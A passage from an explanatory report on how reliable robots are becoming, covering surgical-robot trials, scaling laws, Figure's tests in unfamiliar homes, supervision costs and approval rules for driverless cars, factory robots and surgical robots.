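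Chen and colleagues then added videos of real tissue, in which software had estimated how the instruments moved. Success at cutting rose by an average of 42 percentage points on normal pig gallbladders, but only 23 on abnormal ones, in which the duct and artery had swapped sides or were not fully exposed. Success at picking up a needle rose by 29 points on pig liver and 14 on chicken breast with fake blood. But doubling the number of demonstrations on the artificial model made the needle policies worse on tissue. Success on an artificial model is therefore weak evidence of success in a body, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their success rates on real tissue still leave a lot of room for improvement.

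Training on dead tissue may do little to prepare a robot for live tissue. Yee and colleagues tried starting their policy for live rabbits from one already trained on dead rabbits, but this made almost no difference when they used the full set of live recordings. They concluded that a policy for live tissue has to learn from live tissue. This was one experiment on one operation, but it suggests that the thousands of demonstrations on pig organs may be less useful for patients than their number implies.

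A living body differs from these test set-ups in several ways:

- **Movement.** Breathing shifts the organs, and the gut contracts by itself. *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy*, a 2021 review, compares anatomy to the road in driving, and here the road itself moves. A ventilator makes breathing regular, which is why STAR could time its movements to it. Contractions and the pull of other instruments are harder to predict.
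- **Bleeding.** SRT-H coped with red dye that it had not seen in training. But dye only changes the colours. Real blood can pool over the very structure that the robot needs to see, and somebody then has to find the source and stop it.
- **Smoke.** Instruments that cut with electric current produce smoke, which clouds the camera's view. The rabbit policy applied current for less than 11 seconds in total, so it hardly tested this.
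- **Unfamiliar anatomy.** Different organs can look alike, and inflammation or an earlier operation can change where things are. Researchers can leave such cases out of a trial, but a hospital cannot send those patients away.

Blood and smoke make a robot's mistakes harder to detect, because a robot that can't see the duct can't see that it is off target. Retries therefore fail in the situations where errors are most likely, and no retry can reverse a wrong cut.

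Khanna and colleagues object more generally that AI may never reproduce surgeons' judgement, because surgeons learn through practice and know much that they cannot put into words. This is a strong argument against programming surgery rule by rule, but a weaker one against imitation learning, which copies skills from examples without anyone having to state them. SRT-H learned to recover from a missed grasp this way. The objection is stronger for rare events, because a policy cannot imitate a response that appears in none of its demonstrations.

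Surgery is easier for a robot than driving in some ways, although they also argue that driving is simpler because traffic is more predictable. A surgical robot works in a small, well-lit space on an anaesthetised patient, has no road users to anticipate, and can usually move slowly. Its main disadvantages are still that it has to touch tissue and has no safe way to stop midway.

### Which tasks could surgeons hand over first?

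The order below, in which robots may take over surgical tasks, gives most weight to whether people can reverse a mistake, and then to the evidence from living tissue. The task with the most impressive demonstration does not necessarily come first. Clipping and cutting a gallbladder's tubes has one of the best laboratory records, but a mistake there can injure a patient for life. Moving a camera has a less consistent record in small tests, but a poor view does little harm if the surgeon notices and pauses.

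| Order | Task | Most relevant evidence | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moving the camera | Complete operations in vivo | The surgeon sees a bad view at once and can correct it |
| 2 | Holding thread or tissue | 92% of stitches in a trial with a surgeon | The robot can usually let go and try again, though it can tear tissue by pulling |
| 3 | Steering a flexible endoscope | 16 of 21 attempts in pig tissue | The robot can back out, but a lunge could pierce the wall |
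| 4 | Stitching | Live pigs, with engineered planning | A surgeon can replace a bad stitch, but a missed gap can leak later |
| 5 | Clipping and cutting what a surgeon has exposed | 8 of 8 pig organs; an appendix in 3 of 4 live rabbits | The cut is permanent, but a person has already identified the target |
| 6 | Exposing the structures to be cut | People did this by hand before the SRT-H trials | The robot would have to identify hidden anatomy while cutting towards it |
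| 7 | A whole operation, including complications | None of the trials above attempted it | The robot would need every skill in the list and the judgement to change the plan |

Bone milling and laser eye surgery are not in the table because programmed robots have done the cutting in both for years. Learned control may improve on those machines.

Surgical researchers also propose starting with the tasks at the top of the order. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* calls controlling the camera view and exposing tissue natural places to begin, because automating them relieves surgeons of routine work without replacing their judgement. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* suggests automating camera control, holding tissue, sealing standard vessels and firing staplers along planes that AI has identified. It predicts that all of these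 will come later in the chest than elsewhere, because the lungs move and the great vessels are close by.

These first tasks also save labour sooner, because a robot that holds the camera or the thread can free an assistant even though the surgeon stays at the table. The surgeon and the assistant would both still be needed if the robot only clipped and cut.

The rankings of stitching and clipping are less certain. Clipping could move up if surgeons always checked the target before the robot closed its jaws, since the check would catch the most harmful error. But the robot would then be doing the easy part of the job, and the surgeon would still be responsible for recognising the anatomy.

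The gap between the fifth task and the sixth is much larger. A robot that exposed the hidden tubes itself would have to decide, at each small cut, whether the next strand was scar tissue or a duct. It would also have to recognise when the anatomy was too unclear to continue, but a robot trained only on successful dissections would have no examples of a surgeon deciding to stop.

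## Will more data and better models make robots reliable enough?

More data and larger models are quickly making robots better at working in unfamiliar places. They are much less certain to reduce failures to one in 1,000 or one in 10,000, because success rates in most experiments on the effect of extra data stay well below 90%.

### What robot scaling laws measure

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how much a model improves as its developer adds training data, computing power or parameters. Such formulas gave language-model developers the confidence to pay for ever larger training runs, and robotics companies now report their own. The usual form is a power law:

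*L* = (*c* / *D*)ᵅ

where *L* is the model's error, *D* is the amount of training data, and *c* and α are constants fitted to experiments. With an α of 0.3, doubling the data removes about 19% of the error, and halving the error takes about ten times as much data.

Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports scaling laws for a robot model trained on more than 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation. Smaller models stopped improving with more data, while those above about 7 billion parameters kept improving. But larger models usually take longer to compute each of a robot's movements.

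Figure, the company whose humanoids worked at BMW, reported a scaling law in September 2026. It trained four models on one, two, four and eight units of data from Index, its collection of recordings of people doing everyday tasks, and kept the model size and all later training the same. According to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), the error fell with every doubling. A curve fitted to the three smaller runs predicted the result of the largest with an error of 0.54% of the range covered. The prediction was very close, but it tested the curve over only one further doubling.

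智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) explains that the *L* in Figure's law is the model's error in predicting recorded movements it had not seen. That error can fall while the rate at which robots fail at tasks rises. In the simulations for the rabbit appendix study, the policy that best matched the surgeon's recordings was also the most dangerous.

Even if failures did follow a power law, reliability could take an enormous amount of data. Cutting failures 400-fold, from 4% to 0.01%, would take 400 times as much data with an α of 1, and 160,000 times as much with an α of 0.5. Nobody can work out the right α for failures from Figure's results, because the company compared task success at only two points, with Index and without it.

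### Figure's test in 30 unfamiliar homes

That comparison is still among the best evidence on transfer, a robot's ability to keep performing with objects and in places that were not in its training data. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) describes transfer as the biggest challenge in robotics. Epoch AI calls it the main bottleneck and warns readers not to assume a robot has this ability unless its developer has explicitly shown it.

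Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its robots do three chores in them using the Helix 2.5 model. It ran each chore 140 times with a model pretrained on Index and 140 times with an otherwise identical model without pretraining (*Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, 2026).

| Chore | What the robot had to complete | Success without Index | Success with Index |
|---|---|---|---|
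| Tidying a living room | Put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Folding towels | Fold four towels and put them in a basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Making a bed | Place two pillows and spread the duvet up to them | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's own text rounds the overall result without Index to 9%.

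A robot got no credit for a partly finished chore, and it failed if a person had to step in for safety or if it exceeded the time limit of one minute per toy or three minutes per towel. Figure had collected no data in the homes, and it checked that the toys, towels and bedding were not in the recordings used to teach the chores. According to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), the evaluation was blind, and no chore made up more than 1.9% of the pretraining data.

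Figure calls the result "zero-shot", but only the homes and objects were new to the robots. The company had taught them each chore elsewhere, using a separate version of the model for each one. The comparison also somewhat overstates the benefit of Index. The model without it started from random numbers, whereas most developers would start from a network already trained on images and text, as Figure did for its previous model, Helix 02. A model that started that way would probably have succeeded more than 8% of the time.

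A second comparison avoids this problem. Helix 2.5 did about as well in the unfamiliar homes as Helix 02 did in places where Figure had collected training data, and it needed half as much data on the chores themselves. This suggests that broad pretraining can replace much of the work of preparing a robot for each new site. Factories would benefit too, because retraining robots for each new product is one of their main costs.

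The results are much weaker as evidence of reliability. Tony Zhao, who runs the rival company Sunday Robotics, responded that useful work requires both generalisation and reliability. His company reports that its robot folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%. As 极客公园 points out, each of Figure's attempts covers four towels, so its 62% success rate is not directly comparable. If towels succeed or fail independently, that rate implies about 89% for each towel. On the same assumption, Figure's robot put away about 94% of individual toys. That is much better than the 40% for whole rooms suggests, but Zhao's point still holds.

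Nikolai Ensslen, another robotics entrepreneur, went further and said the results prove that imitation learning does not generalise, because a system that generalises should work every time. This definition is too strict, since people also make mistakes in unfamiliar kitchens. The robots did transfer their skills, but unreliably. According to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026), Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics is not solved.

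### How much do pretraining and practice reduce failures?

Other experiments find that pretraining helps. The Toyota Research Institute compared a pretrained model with models that were each trained on a single task, in 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones. Epoch AI reports that the pretrained model did at least as well on nearly all tasks.

Physical Intelligence found that its models could learn from videos of people, but only after pretraining on a large and varied set of robot data. With little pretraining, the models represented human hands and robot grippers separately, and the two representations overlapped more as the robot data became more diverse. This suggests that robot data and human video are more useful together than either alone.

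Surgical robots can benefit from video in a similar way. In *Surgical WAM*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict how a surgical scene will change, using videos with no record of the instruments' movements. They then taught it four simulated tasks from a fixed set of demonstrations. It succeeded in 77.8% of attempts, compared with 63.5% for the same model trained without the videos.

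These results look different when they are expressed as failures.

| What the developers added | Task | Failures before | Failures after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index recordings | Three chores in 30 homes | 92% | 44% | 52% |
| Videos of people | Arranging a spice rack | 68% | 29% | 57% |
| Videos of people | Tidying a dresser | 75% | 50% | 33% |
| Videos of people | Sorting eggs | 43% | 22% | 49% |
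| Surgical videos | Four simulated surgical tasks | 36.5% | 22.2% | 39% |

Figure raised its success rate more than sixfold but only halved its failures. Physical Intelligence had its robots practice on the job with reinforcement learning, which also roughly halved failures on its hardest tasks. A robot that fails 4% of the time would have to halve its failures almost nine times to reach 99.99% success. Developers can combine several methods, but nobody has shown that the gains multiply, and two methods may fix many of the same failures.

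### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that robots will improve more slowly than chatbots because they have far less data to learn from. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train large language models. Someone reading 240 words a minute, day and night, would read about 12.6 trillion words in that time.

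Teleoperation cannot close such a gap, because an operator who works eight hours produces at most eight hours of data. A hundred thousand years is about 877 million hours, and 10,000 operators each recording 2,000 hours a year would need 44 years to record that much. The 270,000 hours behind GEN-0 are only 31 years of continuous recording. Goldberg also thinks robots will need more data than language models, because physical skills are more complex.

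Recording people directly is much faster. Figure says in *Introducing Index* that data vendors could not supply enough variety, volume or quality, so it built an app through which people record themselves. 智东西 reported that the app was collecting about 35 minutes of human activity every second. A few days later, Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, reported 55 minutes per second from 115,000 weekly users, a plausible rate that works out at just under five hours per user per week. At 55 minutes per second, Figure would collect 100,000 years of recordings in about 30 years, or in about five if the yearly total doubled every year.

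Goldberg objects that human video does not reveal exact movements and that reconstructing three dimensions from flat images is hard. Software can now estimate the movements well enough to be useful. Chen and colleagues estimated the position of instruments in surgical videos with an average error of 6 to 10 millimetres. Adding the videos with these estimates to the training data raised success on real tissue by about 17 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points when the researchers replaced every estimate with zero. The 2.5-point gain may understate the value of the images alone, because labels of zero teach a robot to hold still. Bao and colleagues improved their model using videos without movement data by training it to predict images instead.

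Simulation is another possible source of training data. Researchers have used it to train policies that held tissue aside and placed clips in live animals, and Google DeepMind used simulated attempts to prepare its robot for Mercedes-Benz. Goldberg says simulation works well for running and acrobatics but does not seem to work for dexterity. The animal results show that this was too pessimistic, even for some surgical tasks. Simulation is still least accurate for friction and soft materials, so it helps least with the contact that makes these tasks hard.

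Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make a robot good enough to sell, then collecting data while it works. He gives Waymo and the package-sorting company Ambi Robotics as examples. The data cover the situations that robots actually meet, including those in which they fail. The approach favours tasks in which early mistakes do little harm, so package sorting can benefit long before surgery.

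Surgery already produces a lot of potential data. If each of the 3.15 million da Vinci procedures in 2025 included an hour of instrument movement, together they generated about 360 years of it. But Chen and colleagues note that regulations and robot manufacturers often prevent researchers from recording those movements in hospitals. Getting permission to use existing data could therefore matter more than finding new ways to collect it.

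The 100,000-year figure is also a poor target for a well-defined task, because it describes the data behind models that can discuss almost anything, and a robot at one station needs to know only one job. At an average of 25 miles an hour, Waymo's 271 million rider-only miles are about 1,240 years of driving, or just over 1% of Goldberg's figure. Waymo also learned from simulation and supervised miles, but it clearly did not need a record of everything people do. For the gallbladder robot, researchers recorded only 20 hours of demonstrations. Goldberg's gap is therefore a stronger reason to doubt a general household robot than a robot that loads brackets.

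However, a robot trained on little data may be unreliable. Epoch AI reports that Physical Intelligence collected under nine hours of data for most tasks in a set of challenges that included turning a key, and that its robot failed about half the time.

### Does dexterity need touch?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that many companies are collecting the wrong kind of data. Brooks helped create the Roomba vacuum cleaner and later co-founded a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he competes with the humanoid makers he criticises.

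He starts from the successes of machine learning in speech, images and text, where he says engineers had already found ways to capture and store what matters to people. Telephone engineers worked out which parts of a sound wave a listener needs, cameras preserve the arrangement of light that the eye uses, and writing stores language. There is no comparable technology for touch. If the training data leave out the information people use to control their hands, more of the same data will not supply it.

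A lot of information is missing. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. They detect pressure, stretching and the vibrations of an object starting to slip, while other sensors measure the force in each muscle. Brooks describes an experiment by Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

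The experiment supports a weaker conclusion than the title of Brooks's essay. Losing touch in her fingertips made the woman slower and clumsier, much like today's robots, but she still lit the match using her eyes and the sensation left in the rest of her hand. She also had a lifetime of experience with working fingertips, which a robot trained on video lacks.

Surgery is another counterexample. Most models of the da Vinci surgical robot give the surgeon no force feedback, yet surgeons have performed millions of operations with them, judging force from how the tissue moves. A robot could in principle learn to do the same, though it would be easier if the instruments measured force, especially when blood hides the tissue.

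Developers can also add the missing sense of touch. Figure's *Scaling Helix* describes giving the company's package-sorting robot force feedback, a basic form of touch. Brooks himself praises a device from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that consists of a glove with a robot hand attached. The wearer's fingers move the robot's fingers, which have touch sensors, so each recording pairs a movement with the sensor readings it produced. The Deccan Herald reports that researchers have proposed touch sensors and data from teleoperated robots as answers to Brooks, but that it is unclear whether these will be cheap enough.

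Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, says in the same article that robots can be valuable without human-level dexterity. This is persuasive for well-defined tasks because engineers can often remove the need for touch, for example by adding a tapered guide that steers a plug into its socket or a sensor that confirms a part is in place. It is less persuasive for cutting through scarred tissue, because engineers can't redesign the tissue to make the task easier.

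The evidence on human video fits a limited version of Brooks's argument. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that a robot learned to walk through cluttered rooms from human video alone, with no robot data. Walking between furniture means avoiding contact, so a camera records most of what matters. Towels are also easy to handle, because a robot can see how the cloth hangs and an error of a centimetre is harmless. Driving needs touch least of all. More video will therefore probably help most with driving and moving things around, and least with assembling tightly fitting parts and surgery.

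### How fast has reliability improved?

The most direct way to predict reliability would be to repeat the same test every year and track how often the robots fail. Driving has the longest record of this kind, although it is imperfect. California requires companies that test with safety drivers to report how often the driver takes over or the software hands back control. In its report for 2015, Google's car project, now Waymo, averaged about 1,200 miles between these events. By 2020 the average was about 29,900 miles, having doubled roughly every 13 months.

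The average distance Waymo's test cars drove between disengagements fell to about 8,000 miles in 2021. Waymo drove nearly four times as many test miles that year as in 2020, many of them in San Francisco, so the fall probably reflects harder conditions rather than worse software. Companies also have some freedom to decide which events they must report. The figures still show that reliability can improve quickly under stable conditions, and that about two years of progress can seem to vanish when conditions change.

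METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, compared AI progress in different fields in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). It measured the length of the tasks AI can complete by how long those tasks take people. By this measure, Tesla's driving software was improving much more slowly than AI models were in programming and mathematics.

The evidence on robots that handle objects comes mostly from separate demonstrations. Goldberg said in September 2025 that no robot could change a light bulb. Ten months later, a robot running a Google DeepMind model could usually unscrew one and sometimes screw one in. This is fast progress from a low starting point, but it is little help in predicting how long the remaining failures will take to remove.

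### From 96% to 99.99%

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the rate of improvement. If failures halve every *h* years, the time needed to reduce the failure rate from *f*₀ to *f*₁ is

*h* × log₂(*f*₀ / *f*₁)

The bracket-picking robot at Mercedes-Benz succeeded 96% of the time in late 2026, so *f*₀ is 4%. In the table, its failure rate is assumed to halve either every 6 months or every 18 months.

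| Success rate | Halvings needed | Time if failures halve every 6 months | Time if failures halve every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.0 | 1 year | 3 years |
| 99.9% | 5.3 | 2.7 years | 8 years |
| 99.99% | 8.6 | 4.3 years | 13 years |

The robot would reach 99.99% in early 2031 at the faster rate and in late 2039 at the slower one. No series of tests on this job supports either halving time, so neither date is a forecast. The starting point is also uncertain because Google DeepMind has not published the number of attempts.

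A constant halving time is doubtful because developers usually fix the most common failures first. Each of the rarer failures that remain takes more testing to find, and fixing it lowers the total less. Harder conditions can also undo nearly two halvings at once, as they did in Waymo's series.

The choice of task and the design of the station can matter more than several years of progress in learning. Suppose a camera checks each bracket after the robot places it, detects 90% of the failures, and lets the robot try once more. The failure rate would fall from 4% to about 0.5%, nearly three halvings, with no improvement in the policy. The factory could also separate the brackets before they reach the robot. In Nanchang, the G2 robots already reached 99.99% by their maker's count, though their jobs were probably easier.

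### Can language models control robots?

General-purpose AI models have improved much faster than robots and can now control them to some extent. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested how well several models could control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

This is a striking result for a model that is not a specialised robot controller. It suggests that much of the knowledge a robot needs, such as what a task involves and what to try next, can come from general training. According to 极客公园, the earlier GPT-6 had already changed what some robotics engineers expect, because it could try an unfamiliar task, observe the result and correct itself. A conventional vision-language-action model may just repeat a failed movement.

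But 61% is far below what any factory would accept, and a simulated body leaves out worn joints and slippery parts and models friction inaccurately. A simulator can also pause while a model computes, but a real robot that is losing its balance could fall in that time. Large general models are more likely to supervise faster, specialised policies than to replace them. Epoch AI expects them to be used increasingly to understand instructions, decide where objects belong and track progress through a plan.

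How useful better reasoning is depends on why a robot fails. Better reasoning could help a car recognise a closed lane, or help a factory robot notice that someone has filled its bin with the wrong parts. It could also identify the phase of an operation, which a surgeon did for the rabbit policy. It would help less when a gripper misjudges the depth of a thread by a few millimetres or a bulb's threads do not line up, because those failures come from limits in sensing and control rather than in understanding the task.

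### Could AI speed up robotics research?

AI could also help indirectly by doing more of the research. The endoscope experiment is a small example. An AI coding agent studied the robot's failures and revised its policy, though people still had to authorise every physical run.

AI agents can write control software, design simulations and analyse recordings much faster than people, but they cannot speed up physical trials of robots or cars. If these trials take up 40% of a project's time, the project could go at most 2.5 times as fast, even if the software work were instant. Computing power also takes time to build. Figure has committed $3.5 billion to it, but 极客公园 reports that the new processors will not start to arrive until the second half of 2027.

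Using more robots can shorten the physical trials. Figure says it has built over 350 of its latest humanoids. If they all repeated a one-minute task, they would make 21,000 attempts an hour, and the 30,000 attempts without a failure needed to support a claim of 99.99% reliability would take less than an hour and a half. People or other machines would have to reset the task each time, and the attempts would be far from independent. Even so, a factory-robot developer with a large fleet could test a new policy within days, so faster AI research could lead fairly directly to better robots.

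A developer of surgical robots cannot do the same. Checking its robot's risk of causing major bile duct injuries would take roughly 3,000 operations, each on a different patient, however quickly an AI agent wrote the software.

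## What do supervision, approval and cost add to the timetable?

Even after a robot can do a task reliably, wide use may take years while regulators examine it and buyers work out whether it is worth the cost. A less reliable robot can start work much sooner if a person supervises it. On 3 September 2026, Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in self-driving cars in London. Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) shows a driver in the front seat with hands ready to intervene.

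### One person watching one robot

A supervisor allows a company to earn money and collect data with a robot that is not yet safe alone, but saves no labour. The rate of harmful failures is the robot's dangerous failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that the supervisor misses. If a robot fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours and the supervisor catches 90% of these failures, harm occurs once in 10,000 hours.

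More reliable robots are harder to supervise, because people stop paying attention when nothing goes wrong. Suppose a robot fails once in 1,000 hours and its supervisor catches nine in ten failures, so harm occurs once in 10,000 hours. If an update reduces failures to once in 5,000 hours, but the supervisor gets bored and catches only half of them, harm still occurs once in 10,000 hours.

Psychologists have known about this problem since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial in small steps and report an occasional double step. They missed more of these after the first half hour. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested 26 drivers in a motorway simulator. When the automated car asked them to take over, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels half a mile in 25.7 seconds. Some drivers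 probably took longer because nothing urgent was happening. But they were also prompted to take over, which wouldn't happen if the car failed to detect its own mistake.

In the best-known failure of supervision on the road, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but the software failed to predict her path, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. American crash investigators blamed the driver's inattention and criticised Uber for doing too little to prevent it.

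Surgeons would face a similar problem if robots took over routine steps. Khanna and colleagues want surgeons trained to recognise a robot's errors and take over, and they warn that surgeons could lose skills. A surgeon who rarely clips a duct by hand would have to do it in the worst cases, after the robot had failed.

### One person serving many robots

A company starts to save labour when one person can look after several robots. If each robot needs help *i* times an hour and each intervention takes *m* minutes, one person can serve at most

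60 / (*i* × *m*)

robots. A factory robot that handles a part every 20 seconds with 99% success fails 1.8 times an hour. At two minutes per failure, the limit is about 16 robots.

Staffing to that limit would be unwise, because failures come at random and stopped robots would have to wait for a technician. In a standard queueing calculation with eight such robots per technician, a stopped robot waits about one minute, and the factory loses 9% of its robot time to stoppages. With 15 robots per technician, the wait rises to nearly four minutes and the loss to 15%.

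Driverless taxis already run with few remote staff. Waymo's *Advice, not control* supplements the company's February 2026 staffing figures with weekly totals of more than 400,000 rides and four million miles. Seventy people on duty around the clock work a combined 11,760 hours a week, or less than two minutes per ride. At an assumed $30 an hour, remote help would cost Waymo about 90 cents a ride.

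Regulation can change the cost of supervision. According to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*, Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three cars, though they have since relaxed the rule. Under the old rule, Waymo's February fleet of 3,000 cars would have needed 1,000 people on duty instead of 70, at a cost of more than $12 a ride.

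The rate of interventions is the most important number here. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven American companies he asked refused to disclose it. An earlier letter from his office cites a former Waymo remote operator who reportedly intervened about 30 times a day, although Waymo reported only 21 disengagements for all of 2020. The two figures may count different events, but the gap is a reason for caution about the rapid improvement in California's disengagement reports.

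Remote help also brings delays and errors. Waymo told the senator that messages take 150 milliseconds one way to its American staff and 250 to those overseas. At 30 mph, a car moves 11 feet in 250 milliseconds. The delay matters little when a stopped car needs advice about a blocked lane, but it matters more for Tesla, whose staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. Federal investigators found that one Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it wrong information, although every company told the senator that its software would ignore dangerous advice.

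In surgery, the obstacle is that help has to arrive quickly. Suppose one surgeon covers five operating rooms, and each robot needs the surgeon 2% of the time. Two or more rooms would need the surgeon at once about 0.4% of the time. A bleeding patient can't wait for help the way a taxi passenger can at the kerb, so hospitals would need spare surgeons close by.

### Approval for cars in the United States

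American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, so no federal agency has to approve driving software before it goes on the road. The states decide who may operate it. California has some of the strictest rules, which it revised in April 2026. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California Department of Motor Vehicles, 2026) sets out three stages: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial service. A company must drive 50,000 test miles in each testing stage, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, and submit a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe.

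The mileage requirement is easy to meet. Ten cars driving eight hours a day at 25 mph would finish a phase in 25 days. Meeting it is also weak evidence of safety, since a fleet could drive 50,000 miles without a crash even if its true rate were 60 crashes per million miles, nearly 20 times the national rate for human drivers. The DMV therefore has to rely mainly on the safety argument and its power to restrict a fleet afterwards, as it did with Waymo's freeway driving.

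Covington's *California’s new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) explains that robotaxi companies need separate permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission, whose requirements the new rules leave unchanged. Sinkewicz's *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (2026) reports that Waymo received approval in August 2026 to expand around San Francisco and Los Angeles and to enter Sacramento and San Diego. Waymo opened in San Diego the next month, so approval can lead to service within weeks when a company is ready.

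Approval took much longer for trucks. California first permitted driverless testing and deployment in April 2018, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, but excluded vehicles over 10,000 pounds for another eight years. The rule probably delayed truck companies by less than eight years, because they could work in Texas and their software was not ready for most of that time.

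Federal rules matter more for unusual vehicles. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports that Amazon's Zoox won an exemption in July to charge for rides in cars without steering wheels, once state and local authorities agree. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 of these cars over two years. A federal test of driving ability is further off. An Office of Management and Budget entry describes a planned rule that would begin by asking the public how to assess driverless systems. For now, the federal road-safety agency acts mostly after problems appear, through investigations and recalls.

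Congress could replace the patchwork of state laws. A bill introduced in February 2026 would override state bans, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles*, but earlier versions failed. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that a House committee voted 62 to 2 in May for a highway bill that includes a national framework for driverless trucks. A month later the bill had stalled, according to Bloomberg Government's *Highway Bill in Limbo Over EV Fees, Rail Safety, Senate Timing* (2026).

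### Approval for cars in China and Europe

Chinese companies also move through a series of permits. In October 2026 the carmaker Xpeng got a licence to carry paying passengers in driverless taxis in Guangzhou. China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026) describes this stage as the last major test before full commercial approval.

From 1 July 2027, cars at Levels 3 and 4 must also meet China's first mandatory national standard for automated driving. It includes a way to switch the system off, according to CNA's *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026), and covers remote assistance, according to TechNode. The earlier standard was voluntary, but Asia Business Daily explains that vehicles that fail a mandatory one cannot be made, sold or imported in China.

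The European Union permits fully driverless vehicles, but since 2022 it has let a manufacturer register at most 1,500 of one type a year. At that pace, a manufacturer would need three years to register 4,488 cars, the size of Waymo's fleet in November 2026, however safe the cars were. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) provides a way around the cap for one use only, automated valet parking at no more than 30 km/h.

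Common international rules should reduce duplicated work. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June a United Nations forum adopted regulations requiring audited safety management, driving at least as good as a competent human's, and monitoring after release. The EU, China, Japan, the UK and the United States supported the regulations. Countries still decide who may run a taxi service, so the regulations shorten only part of the process.

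Britain shows how many permissions can remain. Its Automated Vehicles Act dates from 2024 but will not come fully into force until late 2027 at the earliest. Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026) sets out the steps for a pilot service before then:

1. The vehicle needs ordinary approval and registration, plus a special order if it breaks any construction rule.
2. The government has to list it as self-driving.
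3. The operator needs a passenger permit, which lasts 12 to 18 months and requires the consent of the local licensing authority.
4. Once running, the operator must report safety incidents within 24 hours.

By October, London's local authority, Transport for London, had not published its guidance on when it would consent, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). The committee was not convinced that safety results from American cities would carry over to London's streets. This doubt is reasonable because Waymo's advantage varies so much from city to city, but the answer is to collect local evidence.

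Uber and Wayve avoided the driverless permit by licensing their cars as ordinary private hire vehicles. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that a driver must therefore stay in the seat and remain legally responsible. In September, no company in London had completed even the first stage of the driverless permit.

### Approval for factory robots

Approval adds the least time in factories, because in most countries nobody has to license a robot for each job. The manufacturer designs the robot to a safety standard, usually ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. The company that installs the robot then assesses the risks of the whole station. A fenced robot that stops when someone opens the gate is fairly easy to justify as safe, whether its movements are programmed or learned, because the fence keeps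 people away while it moves.

Walking robots are harder to fit into this system. Cutting the power makes an ordinary robot arm safe, but it makes a two-legged robot fall over, possibly onto someone. An ISO group has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that must actively balance. Until factories can rely on it, they have a strong reason to keep walking robots away from people, which removes much of the benefit of legs.

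The EU's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning. A manufacturer can avoid much of this burden by using a learned policy to control the robot's movements and conventional sensors and circuits to stop it.

### Approval for surgical robots

Most surgical robots reach the American market after the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In the review by Lee and colleagues, 44 of the 49 robots used this route, called 510(k). The other five used the De Novo route, for devices with no suitable predecessor.

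This route favours small additions to supervised machines. Lee and colleagues explain that surgeons limit the risk of today's more autonomous robots by reviewing and approving what the machine will do. The same safeguard could probably work for a learned camera controller. Lee and colleagues also warn of "predicate creep", in which each new device is similar to the last but the small changes add up to a device very different from the original.

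A robot that decided where to cut would probably need much more testing. Researchers think regulators might put highly autonomous robots in the highest risk class, which requires premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route. The developer would first need permission to test the robot on a few patients, with a surgeon ready to take over, and would then have to run a larger study comparing it with surgeons. The thousands of operations needed to measure rare injuries would take far longer than the FDA's review.

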